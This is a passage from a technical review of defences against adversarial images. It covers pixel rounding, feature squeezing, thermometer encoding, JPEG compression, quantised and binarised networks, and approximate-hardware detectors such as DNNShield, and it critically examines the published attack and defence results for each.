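With 3 bits per colour channel, two of the levels are about 109 and 146, and values switch from one to the other at 127.5. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8, a red value of 110 can move anywhere from 102 to 118, but rounding always returns it to 109, which removes the change. However, a red value of 120 can rise to 128, which rounds to 146 instead of 109, so the attacker's change of 8 becomes a change of about 36 in the network's input.

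On average, these two effects cancel out. In the linear dog-and-cat classifier used earlier, an attacker with this budget lowered the total by 4.82. With 3-bit rounding and evenly distributed values, only about 22% of the 3,072 values cross to another level in the direction the attacker wants. But each crossing lowers the total by about 0.0071 instead of 0.0016, so the total still falls by about 4.82. An attacker who knows the levels can get the same reduction without changing the other 78% of the values.

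Rounding errors act a little like random noise. In this example, they typically move the total by about 0.11 in either direction. That could restore the label of a minimum-distance image with a total of −0.05, but not that of an image the attacker has pushed to −3.82. Rounding should therefore look much better against attacks that stop at the decision boundary, as noise does.

### Feature squeezing

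Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) made rounding part of a detector in *Feature Squeezing*. They argue that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that the extra detail gives an attacker more ways to fool it. A "squeezer" removes some of this detail by turning many slightly different images into the same one. Besides rounding, they used median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and non-local means, which averages each small patch with similar patches from a wider area. Rounding is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, and median smoothing to remove large changes to a few.

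They first tested each squeezer alone on 100 images from each dataset, against attackers who did not know about the defence. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly. The last two columns give results for two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, one minimising the L2 distance and the other the number of altered pixels.

| Squeezer | No attack | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | Carlini-Wagner, few pixels |
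|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 94.6 | 17 | 13 | 40 | 0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 93.1 | 21 | 29 | 84 | 7 |
| Median smoothing, 2 × 2 window | 89.3 | 38 | 56 | 87 | 88 |
| Non-local means | 91.2 | 27 | 46 | 84 | 11 |

Reducing colour depth to 4 bits restores the correct label for most of the L2 Carlini-Wagner images but does little against FGSM, the crudest attack in the table. Cao and Gong's region-based vote showed the same pattern. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) acknowledge in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* that Carlini-Wagner attacks are easy to counter by squeezing partly because they change the image so little.

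Xu and colleagues did not recommend rounding as a defence by itself. With 1-bit rounding, an attacker can submit an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees a plain grey square, but rounding changes each 0.49 to 0 and each 0.51 to 1, producing whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

Their detector guards against this by comparing the network's predictions before and after squeezing. If g(x) is the list of softmax probabilities for image x, the score is:

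score = ‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁

Suppose the network gives an image a 98% probability of cat and 2% of dog, and gives the squeezed copy 10% and 90%. The score is the sum of the two changes, 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76, close to the maximum of 2. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score and rejects the image if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using only clean images, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it. They measured detection on a separate half of the images, counting only adversarial images that had fooled the network.

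| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Adversarial images caught | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, median | 0.0029 | 98% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 85% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 86% | 8.3% |

These rates are somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose the combination of squeezers that performed best against the same attacks. The rates also depend heavily on how many false alarms the defender accepts. When the detector was allowed to reject at most 1.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it caught 62% of the successful adversarial ones.

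The averages combine attacks with very different detection rates. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every L2 Carlini-Wagner image, but only 21% of FGSM images and 55% of iterated FGSM images. Xu and colleagues suspect that the two older attacks evade detection more often because they change the image more. That fits FGSM but not iterated FGSM, whose average L2 change was 0.37. The L-infinity Carlini-Wagner images changed more, with averages of 0.45 and 0.53 for the two choices of target class, yet the detector caught at least 98% of them.

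The thresholds also differ greatly. On MNIST, squeezing hardly affects clean images, so the detector can reject an image for a tiny change in its prediction. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is 1.14. In a two-class problem, a detector with that threshold would still accept an image if squeezing cut the probability of cat from 95% to 38%, which would change the label.

### Attacks designed for the squeezers

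None of those attacks was designed to withstand squeezing. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) designed attacks to defeat each squeezer, and then a detector that combined rounding with median smoothing. To defeat rounding, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the unprotected network, rounded the image after every step and checked whether the network misclassified the result. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. For median smoothing, they included the filter in the gradient calculation.

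The attacks succeeded on every image, with these average L2 distances:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding, to 1 bit on MNIST and 3 bits on CIFAR-10 | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing, 2 × 2 window | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector combining the two | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing gave almost no protection. On MNIST, a larger 5 × 5 window made the attack easier, reducing the average distance to 0.61. Rounding forced the attacker to change the image more. He and colleagues call these changes small and imperceptible, but the CIFAR-10 average for rounding is nearly twice the common L2 budget of 0.5.

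That average is probably too high. The images that beat the combined detector on CIFAR-10 had an average score of only 0.168, so rounding barely changed the network's predictions for them. Most of them should therefore also beat rounding alone, and their average distance was only 0.601. The attack on rounding had probably missed closer adversarial images. It used no gradient through the rounding step, and He and colleagues say they relied on the optimiser "stumbling across" images that stayed adversarial. They also tried a second method that searched directly among rounded images, but on MNIST with 1-bit rounding it needed an average distance of 7.49, compared with 3.86 for the first method, so using it alone would have made the defence look nearly twice as strong.

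Combining three unrelated detectors, and rejecting an image if any of them flagged it, raised the average L2 distance between original and adversarial images on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11 to 0.18. Images designed to fool one detector also fooled another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair, so combining the detectors added little protection.

### The reply about unlimited changes

Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their own MNIST network and detector. Their detection threshold was 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had used from an earlier version of the defence. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images instead of all of them. Targeted attacks succeeded on 44% of images when the target was the next digit and 24% when it was the class the network considered least likely.

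They also objected that the attacker could change each pixel by any amount. Even in the untargeted attack, the largest pixel change in an image averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of the digits were unrecognisable. When they clipped the changes to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of images and the targeted attacks on none.

The objection is fair, because an attack with no limit on its changes can't refute a claim about a limit of 0.3. But clipping the changes to that limit is a poor way to test the claim. The attack minimises L2 distance, which doesn't require it to spread its changes evenly over the pixels. An attack that searches within the limit from the start, as PGD does, might succeed where a clipped one fails.

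The stricter threshold does not help on colour images either. The CIFAR-10 threshold is 1.14, much looser than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues used, and their CIFAR-10 images scored only 0.168 on average. Xu and colleagues did not test the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 because they lacked a version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack code. Their published detector includes that filter and 5-bit rounding, which might stop some of the earlier images.

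Choosing the cutoff for 1-bit rounding at random for each image reduced the untargeted attack's success from 68% to 17%, with no limit on how much the attacker could change the image. When the attacker prepared for three cutoffs at once, success rose to 46.5%, but the images became even more distorted.

### Raising κ without knowing the defence

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) made standard attacks stronger without adapting them to the detector. They raised the confidence parameter κ for the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD, and the budget ε for iterated FGSM. They used the networks, squeezers and thresholds of Xu and colleagues, and tested 100 images from each dataset. The table shows how often the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack got past the joint detector.

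| Dataset | κ | Attack success | Average L2 change | Average L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.243 |

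According to Sharma and Chen, the original tests also used κ = 10. Those tests included only targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, which at κ = 10 never got past the CIFAR-10 detector in the new study either. Success rose to 32% when the attacker accepted any wrong label. EAD did better still at this low confidence, succeeding 46% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24% on MNIST.

Sharma and Chen conclude that these attacks bypass the detector with "minimal visual distortion". That is hard to accept at the highest values of κ. An L2 change of 2.83 on CIFAR-10 is more than five times the common budget of 0.5 and equivalent to changing every colour value by 13 steps out of 255. The largest change to any one colour value in an image is about 62 steps on average, nearly eight times the usual L-infinity budget. Sharma and Chen judged the distortion by looking at sample images, and the CIFAR-10 samples for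 EAD stop at κ = 50.

On MNIST, the changes are too large to answer the reply from Xu and colleagues. Even at κ = 10, where no image got past the detector, the average L-infinity change was 0.57. This is well above the limit of 0.3 and more than enough to turn any digit into a grey square.

The claim is better supported for the CIFAR-10 attack at κ = 10, where the average L2 change was 0.27. But the study also gives an average for MNIST at κ = 10, where no image passed the detector, so its averages must include images that fooled the network but not the detector. The 32% that fooled both may have needed larger changes than the rest.

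Iterated FGSM got every CIFAR-10 image past the detector with an average L-infinity change of 0.070, or about 18/255. Xu and colleagues had tested the detector at only 0.008, or about 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget of 8/255. Sharma and Chen report only the smallest ε at which the attack's success rate peaked, so the detector's performance at 8/255 is unclear. But their results show that the detector's high detection rates depended on the attack settings.

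### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding also divides pixel values into levels, but it was designed to stop the network from responding to them in a straight line. With l levels, it replaces each value x by a row of l ones and zeros:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The network can learn a separate weight for each digit, so its response need not change linearly with the pixel value. The encoding was meant to reduce the linearity that, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, makes networks vulnerable.

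With this defence, as with rounding, a change smaller than one level can still alter a value's code if the value is close to the next level. For example, raising 0.79 to 0.81 adds another 1 to the row. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that 0.72 and 0.75 get the same code, but wrongly concludes from this that changes smaller than one level have no effect.

The designers attacked their network with a method made for these codes and used the same method for adversarial training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a BPDA attack reduced accuracy without adversarial training to 1% at a CIFAR-10 budget of only 0.015. The attack approximated each entry of the code with min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which rises gradually with the pixel value instead of jumping.

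Under a stronger attack, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding fell from the claimed 80% to 30% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%, so the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack the designers used in training, which was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) also produced adversarial images for an adversarially trained thermometer network, by attacking four substitute models instead of the network itself.

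### Rounding and JPEG compression on ImageNet

JPEG compression also rounds an image, but it rounds the strength of patterns in small blocks of pixels instead of the pixel values. It rounds fine detail most coarsely because people notice it least, so it might also remove adversarial changes, which often look like faint, fine-grained noise. Xu and colleagues cite an early test in which very heavy compression, at quality 10 out of 100, undid at most 30% of successful FGSM attacks with a budget of 16/255.

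Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression at quality 75 on ImageNet. They compared these with random cropping and two ways of rebuilding an image. One keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the rest smoothly, and the other replaces small patches with similar patches from clean images. The attackers did not know about any of the transformations. Guo and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 and multiplied the finished change by a constant to make it stronger. Cao and Gong had found this much less effective than aiming for a large margin from the start.

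All five transformations worked much better when the network had also been trained on transformed images, but in that test the attacker was still computing adversarial images on the old network. When the attacker used the retrained network, still without knowing about the transformation, Guo and colleagues found that rounding and JPEG compression were "weak defenses". They expected the two rebuilding methods to do better because those methods are random and hard to differentiate.

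Athalye and colleagues then bypassed all five transformations, using BPDA for rounding and JPEG compression, and Uesato and colleagues broke JPEG compression with SPSA.

Researchers still compare new defences with rounding and JPEG compression. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 to compare its new methods with 3-bit rounding, JPEG compression at quality 75 and adversarial training. Given the earlier results, doing better than rounding or JPEG compression is weak evidence for a new defence. The comparison with adversarial training is more informative, although that network was trained for a perturbation budget of only 3/255.

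### Why rounding works on MNIST

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether better-chosen colour levels could make reducing colour depth an effective defence. Evenly spaced levels are set without regard to the images. In their simplest example, each image is a single pixel, with values near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns every image into a 1, so the classifier can no longer tell the classes apart. Levels at 0.6 and 1 would keep the classes separate.

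They therefore chose the levels, or for colour images whole colours, from the training data, and replaced each pixel with the nearest one. To attack the defence, they used BPDA with a smoother stand-in than the usual one. With levels c₁ to cₖ, the stand-in is a weighted average that favours nearby levels:

g(x) = Σₜ cₜ · exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σₜ exp(−α|x − cₜ|)

As α grows, this approaches exact rounding. A smaller α gives a gentler curve and a more useful gradient.

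Rounding colours to fewer levels did not work well on CIFAR-10, whether the levels were evenly spaced or chosen from the data. It brought no substantial improvement to an ordinary network, even with an attack budget of only 2/255. Results were similarly poor for traffic signs and ImageNet. On MNIST, however, rounding to two levels greatly improved the robustness of both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Results were weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in the same small greyscale format.

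Chen and colleagues trace the difference to how the pixel values are distributed. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With a budget of 0.3 and a cutoff of 0.5, an attacker can't move a pixel across the cutoff if its value is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If every pixel in a digit lies in one of those ranges, the network receives the same black-and-white picture under any attack within the budget, so its prediction provably can't change. Chen and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy for MNIST.

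Pixel values in colour photographs are spread over the whole range, without wide gaps where the cutoffs between rounding levels could go. Using only a few widely spaced levels discards detail that the classifier needs. Adding more levels keeps that detail but leaves most values close to a cutoff, where an attacker can easily push them across. Choosing the levels from the data doesn't remove this trade-off. Chen and colleagues expect the same problem for defences that round small patches instead of single pixels.

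They conclude that rounding is unlikely to make a non-robust network robust on any but the simplest datasets. Tests on MNIST are therefore particularly misleading. At a budget of 0.4, Xu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network classified 14.8% of PGD images correctly, while an ordinary network with 1-bit rounding classified 87.6% correctly. The attack did not take the rounding into account, but even one that did could not move a pixel below 0.1 or above 0.9 across the 0.5 cutoff. Few pixels in a photograph are that far from the cutoff, wherever it is set.

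## Does lowering the network's numerical precision help?

Designers can also round the numbers inside the network. A network normally uses 32-bit numbers for its weights and for its activations, which are the outputs of its inner layers. Network quantisation uses fewer bits for one or both. Phones and other small devices run quantised networks to save memory, time and power. If lower precision also made networks more robust, these devices would gain that protection without a separate defence.

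### Rounding and the straight-through estimator

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) uses a common scheme that limits every activation to the range from 0 to 6 and rounds it to evenly spaced levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, about 0.86 apart, so an activation of 1.2 becomes 0.86 and one of 1.3 becomes 1.71. In a binarised network, every rounded weight is either +1 or −1.

As with rounded pixels, the gradient of this rounding is zero almost everywhere. This is a problem for the designer as well as the attacker, because training also needs gradients. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which rounds on the way forward but treats the rounding as having a slope of 1 when computing gradients. With Q for the rounding function, Lin and colleagues write it as:

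y = x + stop_gradient( Q(x) − x )

The two x terms cancel, so y equals Q(x). But stop_gradient makes the program treat the bracket as a constant, so the slope of y with respect to x is 1. When training a binarised network, the designer keeps a full-precision copy of each weight and updates that copy. If the copy is 0.03 and a training step lowers it by 0.05, it becomes −0.02, and the weight the network uses flips from +1 to −1.

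An attacker can use the same method, which is BPDA with the simplest possible stand-in, so rounding alone should not stop a competent attacker. A low-precision network may still have unhelpful gradients for other reasons, such as a saturated softmax, and so seem more robust than it is.

A transfer test can reveal gradient masking. The tester makes adversarial images on a full-precision version of the network and tries them on the low-precision one. If these images fool the low-precision network more often than a direct attack does, its gradients are probably masked.

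### Small disturbances shrink and large ones grow

Lin and colleagues found that ordinary quantisation makes networks less robust. Rounding the activations of a CIFAR-10 network to 5 bits lowered its accuracy on clean images only from 94.8% to 94.7%, but under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, it lowered accuracy from 39.3% to 30.2%. In a second network, the same rounding lowered accuracy under attack by about 25 percentage points.

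To find out why, they compared the activations A of a clean image with the activations A′ of its adversarial version:

distance = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

They measured this distance after the first layer for 128 images, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding reduced the distance when the attack budget was at most about 3/255 and increased it at larger budgets.

Rounding probably reduced the distance at small budgets because many activations are close to zero, where a small change can't reach the first cutoff at 0.43. Similarly, an attacker with a limited budget can't push the nearly black pixels of MNIST past their cutoff. If activations were spread evenly, rounding would instead increase the L2 distance. A change of 0.1 would push about 12% of them to another level, each by 0.86. The average change would stay the same, but the L2 distance would almost triple because it gives large changes more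 weight.

The disturbance also grows as it passes through the network. A change of 8/255 is small relative to the image, but by the later layers it is much larger relative to the activations. It then moves many of them to a different quantization level, and the rounding enlarges it further. Lin and colleagues found that the disturbance grew more with fewer bits.

### Limiting how much each layer can stretch a change

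Their defence therefore tries to keep the disturbance small enough for rounding to remove. It limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number k for which the following holds for every pair of inputs:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ k · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each of 16 layers could stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the network as a whole could stretch it by up to 657. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, the constant is the largest singular value of W. Computing this for every layer during training takes too long, so Lin and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss instead:

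(λ/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, the layer preserves the length of every change to its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The rounding steps have no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change can move an activation by a whole level. The penalty therefore makes a disturbance less likely to grow but does not guarantee that it will stay small.

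The table shows the accuracy of the first CIFAR-10 network with and without the penalty, at λ = 0.001.

| Bits per activation | Clean, ordinary | FGSM, ordinary | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |

The penalty repairs the damage that quantisation caused and also improves accuracy on clean images. But most of the gain in robustness comes from the penalty. At full precision, the penalty raises accuracy under FGSM by 9.8 percentage points, and quantisation then adds at most 2.7.

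Most of this gain disappears under PGD. With the same budget of 8/255, the ordinary full-precision network scored 1%, and a 1-bit network with the penalty scored 4%. The defence helped more when combined with adversarial training, raising accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%. However, PGD took only ten steps of 1/255, which add up to little more than the budget, so a longer attack might narrow the gap.

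Lin and colleagues also report that their method consistently improves robustness to transfer attacks, which they take as evidence against gradient masking. But in their own results, the defence lowered accuracy on transferred PGD images from 64% to 50% when used without adversarial training.

A transfer test exposed gradient masking in an earlier defence by Rakin and colleagues, which passes activations through the tanh function before rounding them. Lin and colleagues rebuilt the defence with 2-bit activations and adversarial training. The rebuilt network kept 71.0% accuracy under direct PGD, compared with 50.5% for a full-precision network, but only 61.6% on transferred images, compared with 65.6%. The attack was less successful when it had access to the network, so the apparent gain came from masked gradients. Without the tanh function, the rounded network showed no sign of masking and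 was slightly less robust than the full-precision one.

### Binarised networks

Binarisation, the most extreme form of quantisation, initially looked promising. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) binarised every hidden layer of small MNIST networks. They also trained a version with a small learned scaling factor, which keeps the activations from growing too large. The table shows accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 for the largest networks. For the transfer attack, the researchers made the adversarial images on a small substitute network trained to reproduce the target's labels.

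| Network | Direct attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binarised | 78% | 39% |
| Binarised, with scaling | 16% | 54% |

The binarised network looks far more robust than the full-precision one under direct attack, but the transfer attack leaves only half as many images correctly classified. Scaling removes the apparent robustness. Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected gradient masking. In one of their smaller binarised networks, the logits were about four times larger than in the full-precision or scaled networks, and they compare the effect to defensive distillation, where large logits saturate the softmax. They also suspected a second kind of masking, because binarised layers make the gradients jump from place to place.

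Their best result came from networks with one randomised layer. For every classification, the layer drew each binary weight afresh, and the weight's stored value set the chance of drawing +1. After 100 steps of a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, the smallest such network still classified 71% of images correctly, while nearly all full-precision networks scored zero. After 1,000 steps, its accuracy had fallen to 38%, compared with 19% for an ordinary binarised network.

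These percentages don't measure robustness. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on distance, so any image still classified correctly shows that the attack failed. The large drop between 100 and 1,000 steps also shows that it had not converged. Galloway and colleagues explain that the attacker faces a different network at every step, which is the problem that averaging gradients with EOT addresses.

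Binarised networks can still benefit from real defences such as adversarial training. After training with PGD, the largest scaled binarised network had 85.6% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, about the same as the full-precision network's 85%.

### Repairing the attack on binary networks

An attack can get around unhelpful gradients by not using gradients. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) takes this approach, but according to Gupta and Ajanthan's *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020), it was practical only for small networks on MNIST. Gupta and Ajanthan repaired the gradient instead.

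The first attack on CIFAR-10 networks used 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It reduced the accuracy of full-precision networks to almost 0%, but many binary networks kept considerable accuracy. Adding steps did not strengthen the attack on the binary networks, and adversarial images made on a full-precision network fooled them more often than images made by attacking them directly. Both results suggested gradient masking. A third check did not detect it, because accuracy fell normally as the budget grew.

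Gupta and Ajanthan traced the problem to the two factors in the attacker's gradient. One is the difference between the network's probabilities and the true label, which vanishes when the softmax saturates. The other is the Jacobian, which measures how each logit responds to each pixel. Their attack, PGD++, multiplies all logits by a positive number β before the softmax, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. A smaller β makes the probabilities less extreme, but it also shrinks the Jacobian's contribution, so β can't be too small.

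In one version of PGD++, the attacker chooses β so that the Jacobian's singular values average 1, and also keeps the true class's probability at least ρ = 0.01 below certainty. For d classes, with a gap of γ between the largest and smallest logits, the second condition holds if:

β < −log( ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ)) ) / γ

For the cat photograph with logits of 400, 200 and 100, this allows a β of up to about 0.0176. The logits become about 7.1, 3.5 and 1.8, and the probability of cat falls from almost 100% to 97%. The gradient is no longer zero, so PGD can update the image. The other version of PGD++ picks the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image.

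The table gives accuracy under PGD and under the better version of PGD++.

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | PGD++ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.6% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.0% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-18, full precision, adversarial training | 48.7% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights, adversarial training | 41.3% | 40.7% |

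All of the apparent robustness from binarisation disappears. Adding restarts to ordinary PGD would not have revealed this, since the VGG-16 network with binary weights and activations still had 59.3% accuracy after 20 restarts. Adversarial training holds up for both the binary and full-precision networks, although the binary one is less robust.

Not all the other attacks in the study exposed the networks' weakness. Croce and Hein's loss, which is based on differences between logits, reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0% without any scaling. But a random search that uses no gradients left the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations at 21.5% accuracy, while PGD++ reduced it to almost zero. The failure of a gradient-free attack therefore does not prove that a quantised network is robust.

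Scaling the logits badly can also weaken the attack. When Gupta and Ajanthan set β to 0.1 for the adversarially trained full-precision network, accuracy under PGD rose from 48.7% to 61.3%. That network presumably had small logits already, and shrinking them further made the attack push the input towards all the wrong classes instead of mainly towards the most promising one.

Low precision does not always cause gradient masking. Low-precision networks for ImageNet usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors between layers. Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary FGSM and PGD always succeeded against such networks. They also mention a defence that combines networks of different precision. Its designers found it more robust than full-precision networks, but Tramèr and colleagues broke it by slightly changing the attack's loss.

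### Low-bit networks in 2025

The idea that low precision weakens pixel attacks has nevertheless persisted. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, attacked ImageNet networks at several precisions with FGSM, PGD, a momentum version of FGSM, and AutoAttack. At small budgets, 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more accuracy than 32-bit ones, but their accuracy fell faster as the budget grew.

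Guesmi and colleagues attribute the early advantage to distorted gradients and numerical instability. This explains why attacks fail but gives no reason to think fewer adversarial images exist. Their results for 20-step PGD also raise doubts about the attack itself.

| Network | No attack | Budget 0.015 | Budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 79.3% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Quantised during training | 74.9% | 58.6% | 52.6% |
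| Quantised after training | 71.8% | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| Full precision, adversarial training | 78.3% | 75.3% | 74.5% |

Quantising a finished network gives it almost no protection, so low precision alone can't explain the 52.6%. The last row is even more surprising, because with adversarial training the loss is less than four percentage points at a budget of about 8/255, whereas the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost more than 40 under 20 steps of PGD. The PGD attack behind these results was probably too weak, and transferring attacks from the full-precision network would help show how much of the quantised network's accuracy is real.

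The study's main finding is that adversarial patches, small areas of an image that an attacker can change without limit, can still work after a drastic loss of precision. Patches of 6 × 6 pixels, made on a 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, fooled that network 86% of the time and its 2-bit version 73% of the time. Such patches also succeeded 76% to 88% of the time against Double-Win Quant, a defence that trains and runs the network at randomly chosen precisions. However, they fall outside the usual small perturbation budgets.

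### Approximate hardware

Approximate computing saves energy by allowing small errors in the arithmetic. One defence, Defensive Approximation, uses multipliers that return slightly wrong products. Another, the 2-in-1 accelerator, switches at random between 12 levels of precision. Their designers hoped the errors would disrupt adversarial images but have little effect on ordinary ones.

To test whether this works against high-confidence images, Samavatian and colleagues rebuilt both defences for two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. They made adversarial images with the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD at increasing values of κ. For the switching defence, they made the images on versions of the networks with precision fixed at 4 or 16 bits. Their test of approximate multiplication is not an exact replication, because it used seven 8-bit multipliers from a public library instead of the original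 floating-point one.

Confidence here is the z-score of the largest logit, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average logit. One example image had a z-score of 4.2 after a weak attack and 12 after a strong one. As confidence rose, the share of adversarial images that regained their correct label fell below 20% for most defences. Detecting adversarial images by disagreement between the exact and approximate networks worked better at low z-scores, but the detection rate fell below 50% once the z-score exceeded 8.

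### How DNNShield works

Samavatian and colleagues' defence, DNNShield, introduces larger errors when the network is more confident. It first runs the exact network and uses the z-score to set a limit on how many weights to drop. It then drops a random share of each filter's weights, up to that limit, starting with the smallest. Dropping weights regardless of size flagged more than 90% of clean images.

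DNNShield adds up the absolute differences between the exact and approximate probabilities, the same score that feature squeezing uses. It accepts the image if the score is very low and rejects it if the score is very high. Otherwise, it repeats the approximate run and averages the scores, up to a limit of four or eight runs. If the result is still unclear, it accepts the image.

On average, DNNShield caught 86% of adversarial images on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50, with 6% false alarms on both. Feature squeezing caught 55% and 79%. The table shows detection rates for targeted L2 Carlini-Wagner attacks.

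| Network and κ | Average L2 change | Approximate multiplier | Feature squeezing | DNNShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, κ = 10 | 1.7 | 68% | 84% | 91% |
| VGG16, κ = 70 | 7.4 | 7% | 6% | 84% |
| ResNet50, κ = 30 | 1.6 | 11% | 89% | 100% |
| ResNet50, κ = 140 | 9.2 | 0% | 48% | 89% |

These results show that adjusting the errors to the network's confidence helps against ordinary high-confidence attacks. None of the attackers knew about DNNShield, so the results don't show whether it would withstand an adaptive attack.

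### Attackers who know about DNNShield

Samavatian and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. It picks an ordinary image x_t from another class and tries to give the adversarial image x′ the same probabilities p:

minimise c · f(x′) + γ‖p(x′) − p(x_t)‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here γ sets how closely the attack imitates the ordinary image. Each cell gives the VGG16 result followed by the ResNet50 result, and the last column covers only images that fooled the undefended network.

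| γ | Fooled the undefended network | Average L2 change | Caught by DNNShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100%, 100% | 2.5, 1.4 | 99%, 100% |
| 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 10.1, 8.5 | 95%, 84% |
| 0.1 | 58%, 31% | 41.6, 47.0 | 81%, 39% |

At the highest γ, DNNShield missed 61% of the images that fooled ResNet50, or about 19% of all attempts. These images were visibly distorted, and Samavatian and colleagues conclude that the defence is robust to attackers who know about it.

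The attack on DNNShield leaves out much of what made similar attacks succeed. Hosseini and colleagues beat a noise-based detector by imitating ordinary logits both with and without noise. The DNNShield attack imitates only the probabilities from the exact run, so it doesn't directly optimise the image to behave normally when weights are missing. Probabilities are also a poor target at high confidence, because logit margins of 10 and 20 both give a probability close to 1.

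Samavatian and colleagues also tried EOT, adding noise at each step of the attack. They say that the attack could not converge when the noise varied with confidence, and that fixed noise did not work either, but they do not report success rates or the number of draws per step. They designed both the defence and the attacks, so their results are not an independent check. The failure to converge also suggests that the attack may be faulty. DNNShield accepts about 94% of ordinary photographs, so an attacker with no limit on distance could replace the image with a photograph of another class, and a working attack should find at least that solution.

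## Does adding random noise stop strong attacks?

Approximate hardware makes errors as a side effect of saving energy, but other defences add random noise to a network on purpose so that an attacker can't predict the exact computation. Adding noise to the image restores the labels of many minimum-distance images. However, the range of noise levels that works, called the recovery window, closes as the attacker moves the image further past the decision boundary. More ambitious defences add noise throughout the network, train the network to tolerate it, or average over enough noisy copies to give a mathematical guarantee.

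### Noise in the image, the layers or the weights

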